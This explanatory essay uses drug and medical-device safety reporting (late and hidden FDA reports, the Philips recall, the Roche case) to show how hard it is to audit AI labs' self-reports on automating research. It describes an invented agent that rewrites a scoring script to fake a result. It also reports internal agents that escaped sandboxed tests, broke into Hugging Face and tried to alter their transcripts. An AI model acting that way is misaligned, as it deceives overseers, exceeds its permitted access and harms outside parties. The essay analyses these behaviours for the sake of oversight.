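# What drug and device safety reporting teaches about AI labs' reports on automated research

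## Why regulators depend on the manufacturer's own data, and what AI labs report

Safety reporting for drugs and medical devices is the collection of evidence about the harm a product may do, both before it goes on sale and for as long as people use it. For medicines, this is called pharmacovigilance. Much safety reporting starts from an adverse event, which is harm or suspected harm to a patient that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. In the United States and Europe, the company that makes the product gathers most of this evidence and gives it to the regulator. Its reports are therefore self-reports, meaning that the information comes from the organisation that profits from the product or activity it describes. AI companies have begun to publish self-reports on how much of their own research AI systems now carry out. Outsiders have few ways to check these reports,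 a problem that drug and device regulators have faced for decades.

### Who holds the evidence on a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety and effectiveness of drugs, vaccines and medical devices. In the European Union (EU), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines, and the European Commission decides, on the EMA's recommendation, whether a company may sell them across the EU. The EMA also monitors medicines once they are on sale.

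The FDA and the EMA both judge trials run by others. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a company that wants to sell a drug must first test it and send the agency the results, usually from two well-designed trials. The agency's physicians, statisticians and chemists review those results but, apart from some limited research, do not test drugs themselves. In Europe, the developer also submits the data. The EMA charges companies most of the cost of regulation, on the grounds that they will earn the revenue from sales.

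Once a drug is on the market, regulators still get most of their information about it through the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can choose whether to report an adverse event to the FDA, but manufacturers must report the ones they learn of. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Science of Safety* (2007), a chapter in a review of US drug regulation, the FDA received 422,889 reports of suspected harm from drugs in 2004. Only 21,493 came directly from individuals, most of them health professionals, and manufacturers sent the other 95%. The volume has grown a great deal since then. Before the FDA began merging its databases in March 2026, it was handling about 6 million reports a year across all the products it regulates.

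The company has a commercial interest in reports that understate harm. Regulators approve a drug only if its benefits outweigh its risks, so every harm that counts against the drug makes approval less likely. After approval, a newly discovered harm can lead to a warning on the label or a compulsory programme to manage the risk, and either may reduce sales. Reports can understate harm without fraud, because staff at the company make many small judgments, such as whether a patient's collapse was serious or whether the label already covers it, and each time the company benefits from the answer that makes the drug look safer.

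Regulators use the reports anyway, largely because they have no other good way to detect rare harms. Trials before approval enrol too few people to reveal them. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a drug that 10 million Americans take each year and that causes a serious reaction in one user in a million, or ten people a year. A research database that included 5,000 of the drug's users would show one case every 200 years, on average. A national reporting system would receive about one report a year even if nine in ten cases went unreported. Such reports helped identify liver failure in users of the diabetes drug troglitazone and tuberculosis in users of the immune drug infliximab.

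A company's data can also be evidence against its own product. Trials of another diabetes drug, muraglitazar, showed better blood lipid control and insulin sensitivity, the results its maker needed. But they also showed significantly more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and heart failure among patients who took it.

Adverse event reporting has well-known weaknesses. It is passive surveillance, meaning the regulator waits for someone to send in a report. Some reportable events are never reported (underreporting), and publicity or habit may influence which ones are. The reports also don't include how many people took the drug without trouble. For these reasons, the FDA attaches a disclaimer to its data, quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review, warning that nobody can determine a harm's true frequency from the reports alone. The reports are still useful for discovering that a harm may exist.

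Active surveillance, in which an outside party searches medical records without waiting for a report, avoids some of this but costs money. In 2006 the FDA had contracts with four research groups whose records covered 23.5 million people. Its $1.6 million budget for the work could not fully fund one urgent study of the heart risks of attention deficit disorder drugs.

### What AI companies know about their own research

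AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI might do a little of one of these activities or nearly all of the work in all four. Much of this work depends on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release or without one.

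AI labs' use of AI in their own research is well established. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with staff of leading AI companies and outside experts. One company employee described using internal AI tools to build about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Anthropic has since reported that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, and that the share had reached 26% by August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures among its evidence. OpenAI also publishes its own measurements.

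Outsiders want such figures partly to judge how fast AI will improve. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research produce better and cheaper AI systems, which amount to a larger research workforce and so produce better systems again. But each further advance tends to take more effort than the last. Economists measure the balance between these two effects as the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it equals 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Central estimates from past data run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

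Many experts reject those assumptions. Some participants at the CSET workshop expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit the overall pace of research, a pattern that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times faster. Better data would help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because Toner and colleagues found that both camps could explain away contrary evidence. When AI fails at a task, sceptics see a lasting barrier, while optimists see a fault in the software tools that someone will soon fix.

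Outsiders also need the companies' data to judge how automation affects human oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, since agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them around the clock in a way that few human employees would accept. Finding out which effect is larger requires observations from inside the companies.

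If a company's internal models become much more capable than its public ones, outsiders may also get little warning, learning of a dangerous capability only when it is already in use. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate in the outside world. Some insiders share the concern. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace it.

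For all three purposes the evidence sits with the companies. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do on a set task, and say little about how a lab uses it from day to day. Information about actual use, Toner and colleagues concluded, is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. They gave three reasons for the patchiness:

- Companies often have little incentive to spend resources on collecting the information.
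- What they do collect may be commercially sensitive, because the way a lab builds AI into its research can be a competitive advantage.
- They may share selectively, for example to support a story that attracts investors.

New laws on AI transparency had done little to fill the gap when the workshop report appeared in January 2026. Later that year, Chan and colleagues found that reporting of key indicators was still incomplete and uneven.

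The third reason on the list makes an AI lab's self-report harder to interpret than a drug company's. A drug company gains by understating harm, so a reader knows to assume more harm than it reports. An AI lab gains by overstating how much research its models do if it wants to impress investors, and by understating it if it is worried about public alarm or new regulation. The same lab can have both motives, and a reader who does not know which was stronger cannot correct for either.

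### From event to checked report

Self-reporting has seven steps. Somebody notices an event or activity, records it, classifies it and submits a report. Somebody then analyses the reports, publishes the result and, ideally, checks it. Two invented cases show what happens at each step.

In one case, the keypad on a hospital pump that delivers painkillers sometimes registers one press as two, so a nurse trying to enter 5 millilitres an hour may set the pump to 55. In the other, an AI lab asks an agent, an AI system that works through a task on its own, to test whether a new way of filtering training data improves a model. The experiment shows no gain, but the agent rewrites the scoring script and reports an improvement.

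| Step | The pump | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A nurse finds the patient hard to wake and sees 55 on the display. | A researcher cannot reproduce the gain and finds the altered script. |
| Recorded | The hospital complains to the maker, whose staff open a file. | The researcher enters the case in an incident log, or just repairs the script. |
| Classified | The maker's staff choose between a faulty keypad and a typing error, and decide how serious the harm was. | The lab's staff choose between a bug and an attempt to hide a failed result. They also decide whether the run counts as research done by AI. |
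| Submitted | The maker sends a report to the FDA. | The lab tells a government body or an outside evaluator, or tells nobody. |
| Analysed | The maker and the FDA look for similar faults and compare them with the number of pumps in use. | The lab works out how often agents tamper with results, and what share of tasks they finish alone. |
| Published | The report appears in a public database. | A figure appears in a blog post or a risk report. |
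| Checked | An inspector compares the maker's complaint files with what it sent. | An outside evaluator compares a sample of the agent's logs with the published figure. |

Someone who sees only the later steps of the reporting chain cannot detect information lost at an earlier one. An FDA analyst who works only from submitted reports, for example, cannot tell that the manufacturer failed to report a complaint. The final check is an audit if an outside party compares the report with the underlying records, and how much the audit can find depends on how far back in the chain the auditor may look. An audit that starts from the complaint files will miss any fault that no nurse noticed.

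An AI agent generates much of the record of its own work, whereas a medical pump has no part in writing its complaint file. This usually helps the auditor, provided the record is intact. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, running security tests that were meant to be isolated, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

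How a manufacturer classifies a harm can decide when the regulator hears of it. For drugs, a manufacturer must send an expedited report within 15 days if the outcome was serious and the label does not already describe the event. The FDA explains that the company sends all other reports in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Two judgments by the company's own staff can therefore turn a delay of two weeks into one of many months. Anthropic's 26% depends on a similar judgment by its staff about where to draw the line between high-level supervision and closer supervision.

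Regulators can also fail to analyze reports adequately. The cholesterol drug cerivastatin caused a dangerous breakdown of muscle in some patients. FDA staff later worked out that a statistical method the agency lacked at the time would have confirmed the link after six months of sales, using reports already on file. The manufacturer's reporting was not the obstacle in this case.

### Missing, late and slanted reports

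Different reporting failures can look equally reassuring to an outsider. Suppose the pump's maker has received twelve complaints about the keypad by December, but the public database shows only seven reports. The other five could be missing because the maker blamed them on careless typing and never sent them, or late because it will not send them until spring.

Or the maker might send all twelve on time but analyse them in a way that favours the company. In its summary for hospitals, it might write that the fault affects 1.2 pumps in every thousand, having divided by the 10,000 pumps it has ever sold. Only 4,000 are still in use, and among those the rate is 3 in a thousand.

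Late reports, missing reports and slanted summaries each need a different test. Lateness is the easiest to prove, because the complaint and the report are both dated. To find missing reports, an auditor has to compare the company's whole file with what the regulator received, or search hospital records for cases the company never heard about. A slanted summary would pass both of those checks, so someone outside the company needs the underlying data and the freedom to redo the calculation.

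The same distinctions apply to an AI lab. If the researcher repairs the scoring script and tells nobody, a report is missing. If the lab discloses the episode a year later, the report is late, and by then the lab may have replaced the model and given its successor more of the research. The analysis can also be slanted. Suppose agents attempt 200 research tasks and finish 90 without help, a success rate of 45%. The lab excludes 60 tasks that its staff stopped partway, calling them invalid, and announces that its agents complete 64% of their work alone. The logs contain every run and the lab published the figure on time, but only a reader with the full list of 200 tasks could find the missing 60.

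## Late, missing and exempted reports on medical devices in the United States

In the United States, the maker of a medical device has a fixed number of days to tell the FDA about a harm or a dangerous fault. The FDA publishes most of these reports, with the dates when the company learned of the event and when the agency received the report, so outsiders can check whether the company met its deadline. Researchers who checked found about 600,000 late reports in little more than three years. Others have found deaths recorded as injuries or malfunctions. In 2019, journalists revealed that the FDA had allowed some companies to keep millions of reports out of public view.

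### What a manufacturer must report, and when

The basic duty appears in the government's online edition of federal regulations, in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* A manufacturer must send the FDA a report when it receives information, from any source, that reasonably suggests either of the following:

- One of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury.
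- One of its devices has malfunctioned, and the same malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) uses broad definitions. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A device can count as having contributed to a harm even if the user made a mistake.

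The pump discussed earlier has a keypad that sometimes registers one press as two. If a patient almost stops breathing after an overdose, the maker must report the event whether it blames the keypad or the nurse. If the nurse notices the wrong setting in time and nobody is hurt, the duty to report depends on what the maker decides was the cause. A keypad that doubles a digit has malfunctioned in a way that could kill the next patient, so the maker must report it. If the maker decides that the nurse mistyped, there was no malfunction and it need not report anything. Such judgments affect most of the system, because about two-thirds of manufacturers' reports concern malfunctions.

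The manufacturer must report the event within 30 calendar days of the day any of its employees learns of it. If a repair technician writes down the keypad fault on 3 March, the report is due by 2 April, even if the complaints department does not see the note until May.

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* sets out two situations in which a shorter deadline of five working days applies. In the first, the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The five days start later in this case, when the need for action becomes clear to someone who handles adverse event reports or who manages regulatory, scientific or technical staff. A trend across many complaints can be enough to make it clear. In the second, the FDA has asked in writing for five-day reports, and the company must then report every similar event within five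 working days for as long as the FDA specifies.

The manufacturer must also investigate each event, try to fill any gaps in what the hospital told it, and send a supplementary report if it learns more. It does not have to report an event if the information it has would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment to conclude that the device was not involved. That person can be a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, and the regulation does not require them to come from outside the company.

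However, the company must record its reasons for not reporting and keep that record for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. FDA staff may read and copy these files, so an inspector can examine the reports a company decided not to send, much as inspectors of drug safety departments do.

Hospitals have a narrower reporting duty than manufacturers. They must tell the manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, and must also tell the FDA about the deaths. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices don't have to report anything. Much of what the FDA learns about a device therefore depends on what people choose to tell the manufacturer and what the manufacturer does with that information.

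### What the public database holds

The FDA publishes the reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, or MAUDE. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Each entry names the device and its maker, gives codes for what went wrong and describes the event in words. It also gives the type of event, such as death, serious injury or malfunction. The FDA removes trade secrets and most personal details before publication.

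The FDA warns that these reports, like its drug data, cannot show how often a product causes harm. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* adds that readers should not use them to compare devices or to follow changes over time. A report is also not an admission that the device was at fault.

A MAUDE search covers only the last ten years of reports, although the FDA offers older ones as separate files. Each search returns at most 500 records (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026, *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System*). Researchers who want to study reporting as a whole have to download the files and write their own software.

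### How many reports arrive late

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined how long manufacturers took to report adverse events. They had heard anecdotes about late reports but knew of no study that had measured the problem for devices. They took all 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022, and counted the days between the manufacturer receiving word of an event and the FDA receiving the report.

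| Time from company's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were therefore definitely late, and two-thirds of those were more than six months old when they arrived. BMJ Group's press release for the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a figure of over 1.2 million, but this includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have arrived on time. Some dates implied that the FDA had received the report before the company knew of the event. The company itself supplies the date it learned of the event, and if it leaves that field blank, outsiders cannot check whether the report was on time.

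Manufacturers were late with about 7% of death reports (1,004 of 13,587), compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But they were late more often when the device was high-risk. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for devices in the FDA's highest risk class, compared with 6.9% for those in the lowest.

These figures may understate lateness, because Everhart and colleagues applied the 30-day limit to every report. A report due in five working days that arrived on day 25 would have counted as on time. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, said that the database did not show which reports had the shorter deadline, but the FDA's current guide to MAUDE lists a field for this information.

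Three of more than three thousand manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. Thirteen devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Many of the devices with large numbers of late reports, such as infusion pumps and glucose monitors, were ones that patients depend on from hour to hour. Everhart and colleagues argued that on-time reporting is feasible, since most companies had far fewer late reports.

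BD's explanation makes the ranking harder to interpret. A spokesman told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020, the company searched 2 million service records going back to 2018. He said the late reports came from those records, not from customer complaints that BD had delayed. This is a weak defence under the regulation, which covers information from any source and counts the time allowed for reporting from when any employee has it. But about 150,000 of the late reports may exist because BD searched its old records. A company that never searched its service records would have fewer late reports in MAUDE, even though it could be worse at reporting.

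Late reports also tend to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its maker steadily filed reports on time for much of the period, then filed every late one in the month it recalled the device. Before that month, an analyst watching the database would have seen a company that reported on time. Everhart told Schneider that, because so much of the lateness comes in spikes, the FDA apparently cannot stop it before it happens.

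The dates do not show why a company was late. It may have withheld bad news or spent months verifying a complaint. Verifying a complaint is easier to forgive, but it need not delay the report, because the regulation lets a manufacturer file what it knows within 30 days and correct the report later.

Other researchers can check these findings using *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"* (Everhart, 2025), which contains the material needed to reproduce the study's figures. No company had to cooperate, because the FDA had already made both dates public.

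### Events that nobody reports

Everhart and colleagues worked only from submitted reports, so a manufacturer that reported half of the events it was required to, all within 30 days, would have had a perfect record in their study.

Surveys of health workers suggest that many adverse events involving medical devices never reach a manufacturer or regulator. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey on materiovigilance among healthcare professionals* combines such surveys. In 16 studies with 4,881 participants, about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device. In 17 studies with 5,373 participants, about 17% had ever reported one. These figures suggest that most health workers who see a problem with a device never report one. They can't be used to calculate a rate of underreporting, because results varied widely between the studies and someone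 who has reported once may have ignored many other events.

Other events reach the manufacturer and go no further. These usually come to light through an inspection, a lawsuit or a leak.

### The Philips recall

In June 2021 Philips recalled sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. Patients risked inhaling foam particles and the gases the foam gave off. The recall eventually covered more than 15 million devices, making it one of the largest in recent years, according to MedTech Dive.

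From 2011 to April 2021, by the FDA's count, Philips filed 30 reports that it linked to the breakdown of the foam. But a joint investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

Inspectors visited Philips's plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, between August and November 2021. Their report listed at least 14 occasions, including tests and assessments, when Philips had become aware of concerns about the foam or its emissions. The first was in April 2016, five years before the recall, and the last was in January 2021. None of this was visible in MAUDE. The inspectors found it because they could read internal test reports and compare them with what the company had done.

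Philips has said that it received a limited number of complaints before the recall and assessed them case by case. The regulation allows this. When a customer complained of black specks in a breathing tube, the company had to decide whether the same fault would be likely to cause a serious injury if it happened again. Staff who assessed each complaint separately could answer no every time, but they might answer differently if they considered thousands of complaints and several worrying laboratory tests together. This is presumably why the five-day rule mentions trend analysis.

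By early 2024, after the recall, the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports about the foam, including 561 reports of a death. The jump from 30 shows how little the count in MAUDE had to do with the number of people who had, or thought they had, a problem with their machine. It does not measure how much Philips had concealed, because news coverage and the prospect of compensation encouraged people to report, and a report does not prove that the foam caused the harm.

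In April 2024, almost three years after the recall, Philips accepted a consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces) that restricted its US sales of new sleep apnoea machines until it met several conditions. That month it also agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury claims, without admitting liability. Members of Congress cited the case when they called for a review of how the FDA oversees devices.

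### Deaths filed under other headings

A manufacturer can report an event on time and still make it hard to find. The company chooses whether to label the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else, and the choice affects how closely the FDA looks at it. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (Lalani et al., 2021) says that the agency routinely reviews every report only in the death category, but the FDA's guide to MAUDE, its database of device reports, says that it reviews all reports.

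Lalani and colleagues looked for deaths that had been reported under other labels. They used a language-processing program to search the written descriptions in reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient died" and "patient expired". The program found 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death. The people who filed them had labelled 151,145 as deaths, and about 139,000 had a different label or none.

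These terms can also appear in a report about a patient who survived, so the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports without the death label, along with others chosen by search term. They estimated that the patient had died in 23% of the reports without that label, or about 31,552. Of all the deaths they identified, 17% were filed under another heading.

Some of these labels were correct. The FDA says a report that mentions a death should have the death label only if the person reporting believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. Suppose a man with advanced cancer receives too much painkiller from the faulty pump, recovers, and dies of his cancer a month later. The maker can properly report an injury and mention the death in the description. If he dies the next morning instead, the cause is much less certain. Lalani and colleagues point out that the FDA requires the death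 label when the cause of death is unknown, but the manufacturer's staff decide whether it is unknown.

Lalani and colleagues could find these cases because the FDA publishes each report's written description along with its label. If MAUDE had held only the labels, or only yearly totals, everyone outside the companies and the FDA would have taken the 31,552 deaths for injuries and malfunctions.

### The reports the FDA kept out of public view

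The FDA can change the reporting rules for a particular company. It may grant an exemption in writing, at the company's request or on its own initiative, and may replace individual reports with quarterly or yearly ones. The regulation does not require the FDA to announce these changes.

From the late 1990s the agency used this power to run a scheme called alternative summary reporting. Manufacturers of certain devices could send the agency a private quarterly spreadsheet summarising common problems instead of filing a public report on each one. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Hidden FDA reports detail harm caused by scores of medical devices* (2019), deaths still had to go into MAUDE, but serious injuries and malfunctions did not.

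KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, exposed the scheme in March 2019. About 100 devices had exemptions, and at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said he had never heard of the scheme, according to MassDevice's *Report FDA hiding millions of adverse event reports from docs, public*.

Medical Device Network reported that the FDA wanted the scheme to reduce paperwork and save time. According to MassDevice, the agency intended the summaries for problems it already knew well. This makes some sense, because if a device fails in the same way thousands of times a year, an FDA analyst learns almost nothing from one more individual report, and somebody has to process it.

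Exemptions can leave the people who use a device unaware of a problem that the FDA knows about. Surgical staplers were among the exempted products. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon in Florida, saw a stapler malfunction and then surveyed leading surgeons. More than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Kwazneski did not know that the makers could file their reports where surgeons would never see them, and told KFF Health News that "it seemed like a cover-up".

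KFF Health News began requesting the files under freedom of information law in September 2018. The FDA estimated that it would need up to 22 months and refused to speed up the request, saying there was no "compelling need" to release the information. It did not announce that it would close the scheme until after the stories appeared. In June 2019 it published the old reports, which by KFF Health News' count covered 5.7 million incidents.

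Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said the agency had been winding the scheme down since 2017 and had now withdrawn exemptions from 13 manufacturers. RRY Publications' *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data* describes the replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program. Manufacturers can still combine events into a quarterly summary, but the summary appears in MAUDE. This seemed to end the secrecy while still reducing paperwork.

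*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that a study published in The BMJ in November 2026 found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions it never made public, and that manufacturers were relying on it more. The summaries were also poor. In 57% of summaries, the manufacturer described the event with the code for an adverse event without any identified problem in the device or its use. In 38%, the manufacturer chose "insufficient information" in the field for what was wrong with the device.

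In 11% of the summaries, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event. MAUDE has a field for the number of events in a summary. If a company describes 50 malfunctions but enters 1, anyone who adds up the field will miss 49. In the study, this error left nearly 12,000 events out of the total.

The new failure is less complete than the old one because the summaries are in the database, where researchers could find the errors. But a doctor who looks up a device may see one vague entry and have no way of knowing that it covers dozens of malfunctions.

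### Databases and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it launched in March 2026 to combine seven databases that had cost about $37 million a year to run. It planned to move device reports into the new system by the end of May and to publish them as they arrive. The move seems to have taken longer. In July, The Capitol Forum's *Maude Monthly* (2026) still described MAUDE as a working database with monthly updates.

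Real-time publication would remove the delay of up to a month between the FDA receiving a report and publishing it online. It would not shorten the time a report spends with the manufacturer, which exceeded six months for 402,891 of the reports in Everhart and colleagues' study. The Capitol Forum also reported that Medline, a medical supplier, had filed hundreds of late reports. Like BD's, these were filed only after the FDA had scrutinized the company.

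Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to use its existing enforcement powers, which range from sending warning letters to seizing products or seeking criminal prosecution. They argue that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the agency tolerates late reports. They also recommend that the FDA require the company's notification date on every electronic report, which would deal with most of the 685,094 reports that nobody could classify. And they suggest that the FDA or an independent body regularly publish a list of the companies and devices with the most late reports, so that hospitals could consider it when they buy.

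Such a list might discourage companies from searching their old records, since BD would have been at the top partly because it searched its own. The FDA could reduce that risk by listing separately the reports that a company finds and discloses in its own review, and by reserving the harshest penalties for reports that only an inspector uncovers.

Even with better enforcement, the FDA would still be waiting for manufacturers to report. Everhart and colleagues would prefer active surveillance of medical records and insurance claims. Most devices already have an identifying code, but an analyst can connect a patient's injury to a particular pump only if the hospital or insurer has recorded the pump's code in that patient's file. Everhart and colleagues therefore want these codes added to health records and claims. The FDA could then detect a cluster of overdoses among users of one pump model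 even if the manufacturer had never opened a complaint file.

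## The Roche inspection of 2012 and how drug safety departments are audited

In early 2012, inspectors from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) made a routine visit to the UK headquarters of the Swiss drug company Roche. They learned of about 80,000 reports from a patient programme in the United States that Roche had never assessed as possible side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths. They had never left the programme, so they were not in any regulator's database. The inspectors could find them because European law lets them examine a company's safety department from the inside. European regulators later found no new danger in the medicines, and the European Commission closed the case in 2017 without a fine.

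### Why nobody had assessed the reports

Genentech, an American company in the Roche group, ran a programme called Access Solutions, which helped patients and doctors with insurance cover and payment for its medicines. McKesson was one of the contractors on the programme, according to Carr's *Roche v SOS for Health* (2014), the High Court judgment that gives the fullest public account of the case. The MHRA said that Genentech and McKesson had both received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on.

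Suppose a man rings such a programme to cancel his wife's next delivery of medicine, because she has died of liver failure. The clerk stops the shipment, records the death and closes the file. To a drug safety specialist, the call might be the first sign that the medicine damages the liver.

The European Medicines Agency explained in June 2012 that the programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it managed reimbursement and deliveries. Many of the drugs were cancer treatments, so many patients would have died of their disease. The 15,161 deaths are therefore not a count of people Roche's medicines harmed. But European law required the company to report, within 15 days, any suspected reaction outside the EU that was serious and unexpected, and nobody could tell which deaths met that test without assessing them.

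Cheng's *Medicine agency* (2012), an Associated Press story, quotes a Roche spokesman who said that the programme had not sent its reports to Roche's own safety database and that this was not intentional. According to Carr, the MHRA decided in July 2012 not to ask its enforcement group to look for possible crimes.

Roche also argued in court that the duty to report fell only on the company that held the European licence, which could not be at fault for information that Genentech's contractor had kept to itself. On that reading, a company could have kept reports out of the system by hiring a contractor that took the calls and did not pass the information on. The MHRA relied on EU guidance, under which the 15 days start when anyone at the company, or at an organisation under contract to it, has the basic facts. Carr found the point arguable and left it to the European Commission, which closed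 the case without publicly settling it.

### How many reports there were

The figure of 80,000 was an early count that Roche supplied during the inspection. The European Medicines Agency published it with a note that newer information from the company pointed to a smaller number, which the authorities still had to verify. The agency also did not know how many of the cases had already reached regulators by another route, such as a report from the patient's doctor.

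PharmaTimes' *Roche Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe* gives Roche's later figure of 23,000 unreported adverse events, 13,000 of them fatal. The agency's 2013, 2016 and 2017 announcements on the case do not mention this revision. In June 2012 the agency had used the number 23,000 for a different count, the suspected reactions in Roche's ordinary reporting systems that the company had not properly evaluated or reported, with about 600 more from clinical trials. So it is unclear whether Roche's lower figure covers the same reports as the original 80,000.

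Between May and July 2013, Roche told the European Medicines Agency that Genentech had discovered about 1.2 million additional records from Access Solutions. These were source documents that might contain safety data, though most may have contained none. The first inspection had ended more than a year earlier, and neither the inspectors nor, apparently, Roche's safety department had known that the records existed.

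### What the regulators concluded about the medicines

The MHRA brought forward its next inspection because of the new records. It returned to Roche in October and November 2013 and also spent five days at Genentech. The inspectors reported two critical, two major and at least two minor findings. They told the European Medicines Agency that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the corrections it had agreed to.

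On 19 November, while the inspectors were still at Genentech, the European Medicines Agency announced the result of its medical review. It had examined 19 medicines with EU-wide licences and others with national licences. It found no important new safety concerns in the additional data, and patients did not need to change their treatment.

That conclusion was provisional, since Roche was still sending data. In July 2016, the European Medicines Agency's *Infringement procedure against Roche* reported that the further data had not changed it. According to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*, the agency had by then assessed all the periodic safety reports that Roche submitted from May 2013 to January 2016. This is good evidence that the unassessed reports did not conceal a large and obvious danger. It is weaker evidence against subtle dangers, because a record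 a billing clerk made years earlier may contain too little information about a patient's illness to judge its cause.

### Five years of proceedings and no fine

A 2007 EU regulation allows the Commission to fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for breaking certain duties, including the duty to report serious reactions. Roche was the first company to face proceedings under it. European Biotechnology reported that Roche could be fined up to $685 million.

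The European Medicines Agency opened the case in October 2012 at the European Commission's request and delivered its report in April 2014. The Commission sent the file back for further inquiry in July 2015, and the agency completed that inquiry in July 2016. In December 2017 the Commission announced in *Pharma investigations* (2017) that it had closed the case "without penalty". It had never issued a statement of objections, which sets out formal charges. The European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* explains that the Commission was satisfied with the company's corrections. Roche told the Commission that it accepted all the inspection findings.

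The law firm Van Bael & Bellis welcomed the outcome in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), arguing that the Commission had rightly treated fines as a means of improving compliance, and had accepted thorough repairs in place of punishment. *Drug companies enjoy impunity from EU authorities* (2019), from the French drug bulletin Prescrire, called the decision deliberately weak. Prescrire partly blamed the regulation, which it said permits a fine only if the breach has substantial consequences for public health and the company fails to cooperate.

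The regulation is less restrictive than that. The text Carr quotes lists possible consequences for public health as only one of several grounds for a fine. Another is that the breach affected more than one EU country. The Commission must also weigh cooperation. It could therefore have fined Roche and chose not to. Prescrire's point about incentives is stronger. Roche could not have known that the reports were harmless when it left them unassessed, so a regulator that excuses the failure because no harm was found rewards the company for being lucky.

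Inspectors depend on staff to explain how things work and volunteer what went wrong, but staff may say less if their answers could cost the company hundreds of millions in fines. This problem emerged when Roche took the MHRA to court, complaining that the inspectors had gathered evidence for the penalty case during what looked like a routine visit. Roche's head of inspections said that if he had understood this, he would have had lawyers check the company's answers and abandoned its usual open dialogue with inspectors. Carr dismissed the claim, noting that the inspectors had told Roche at the start that their report might feed into the penalty case. The Court of Appeal also found that the MHRA had acted lawfully, according to Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015).

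### How an inspection works

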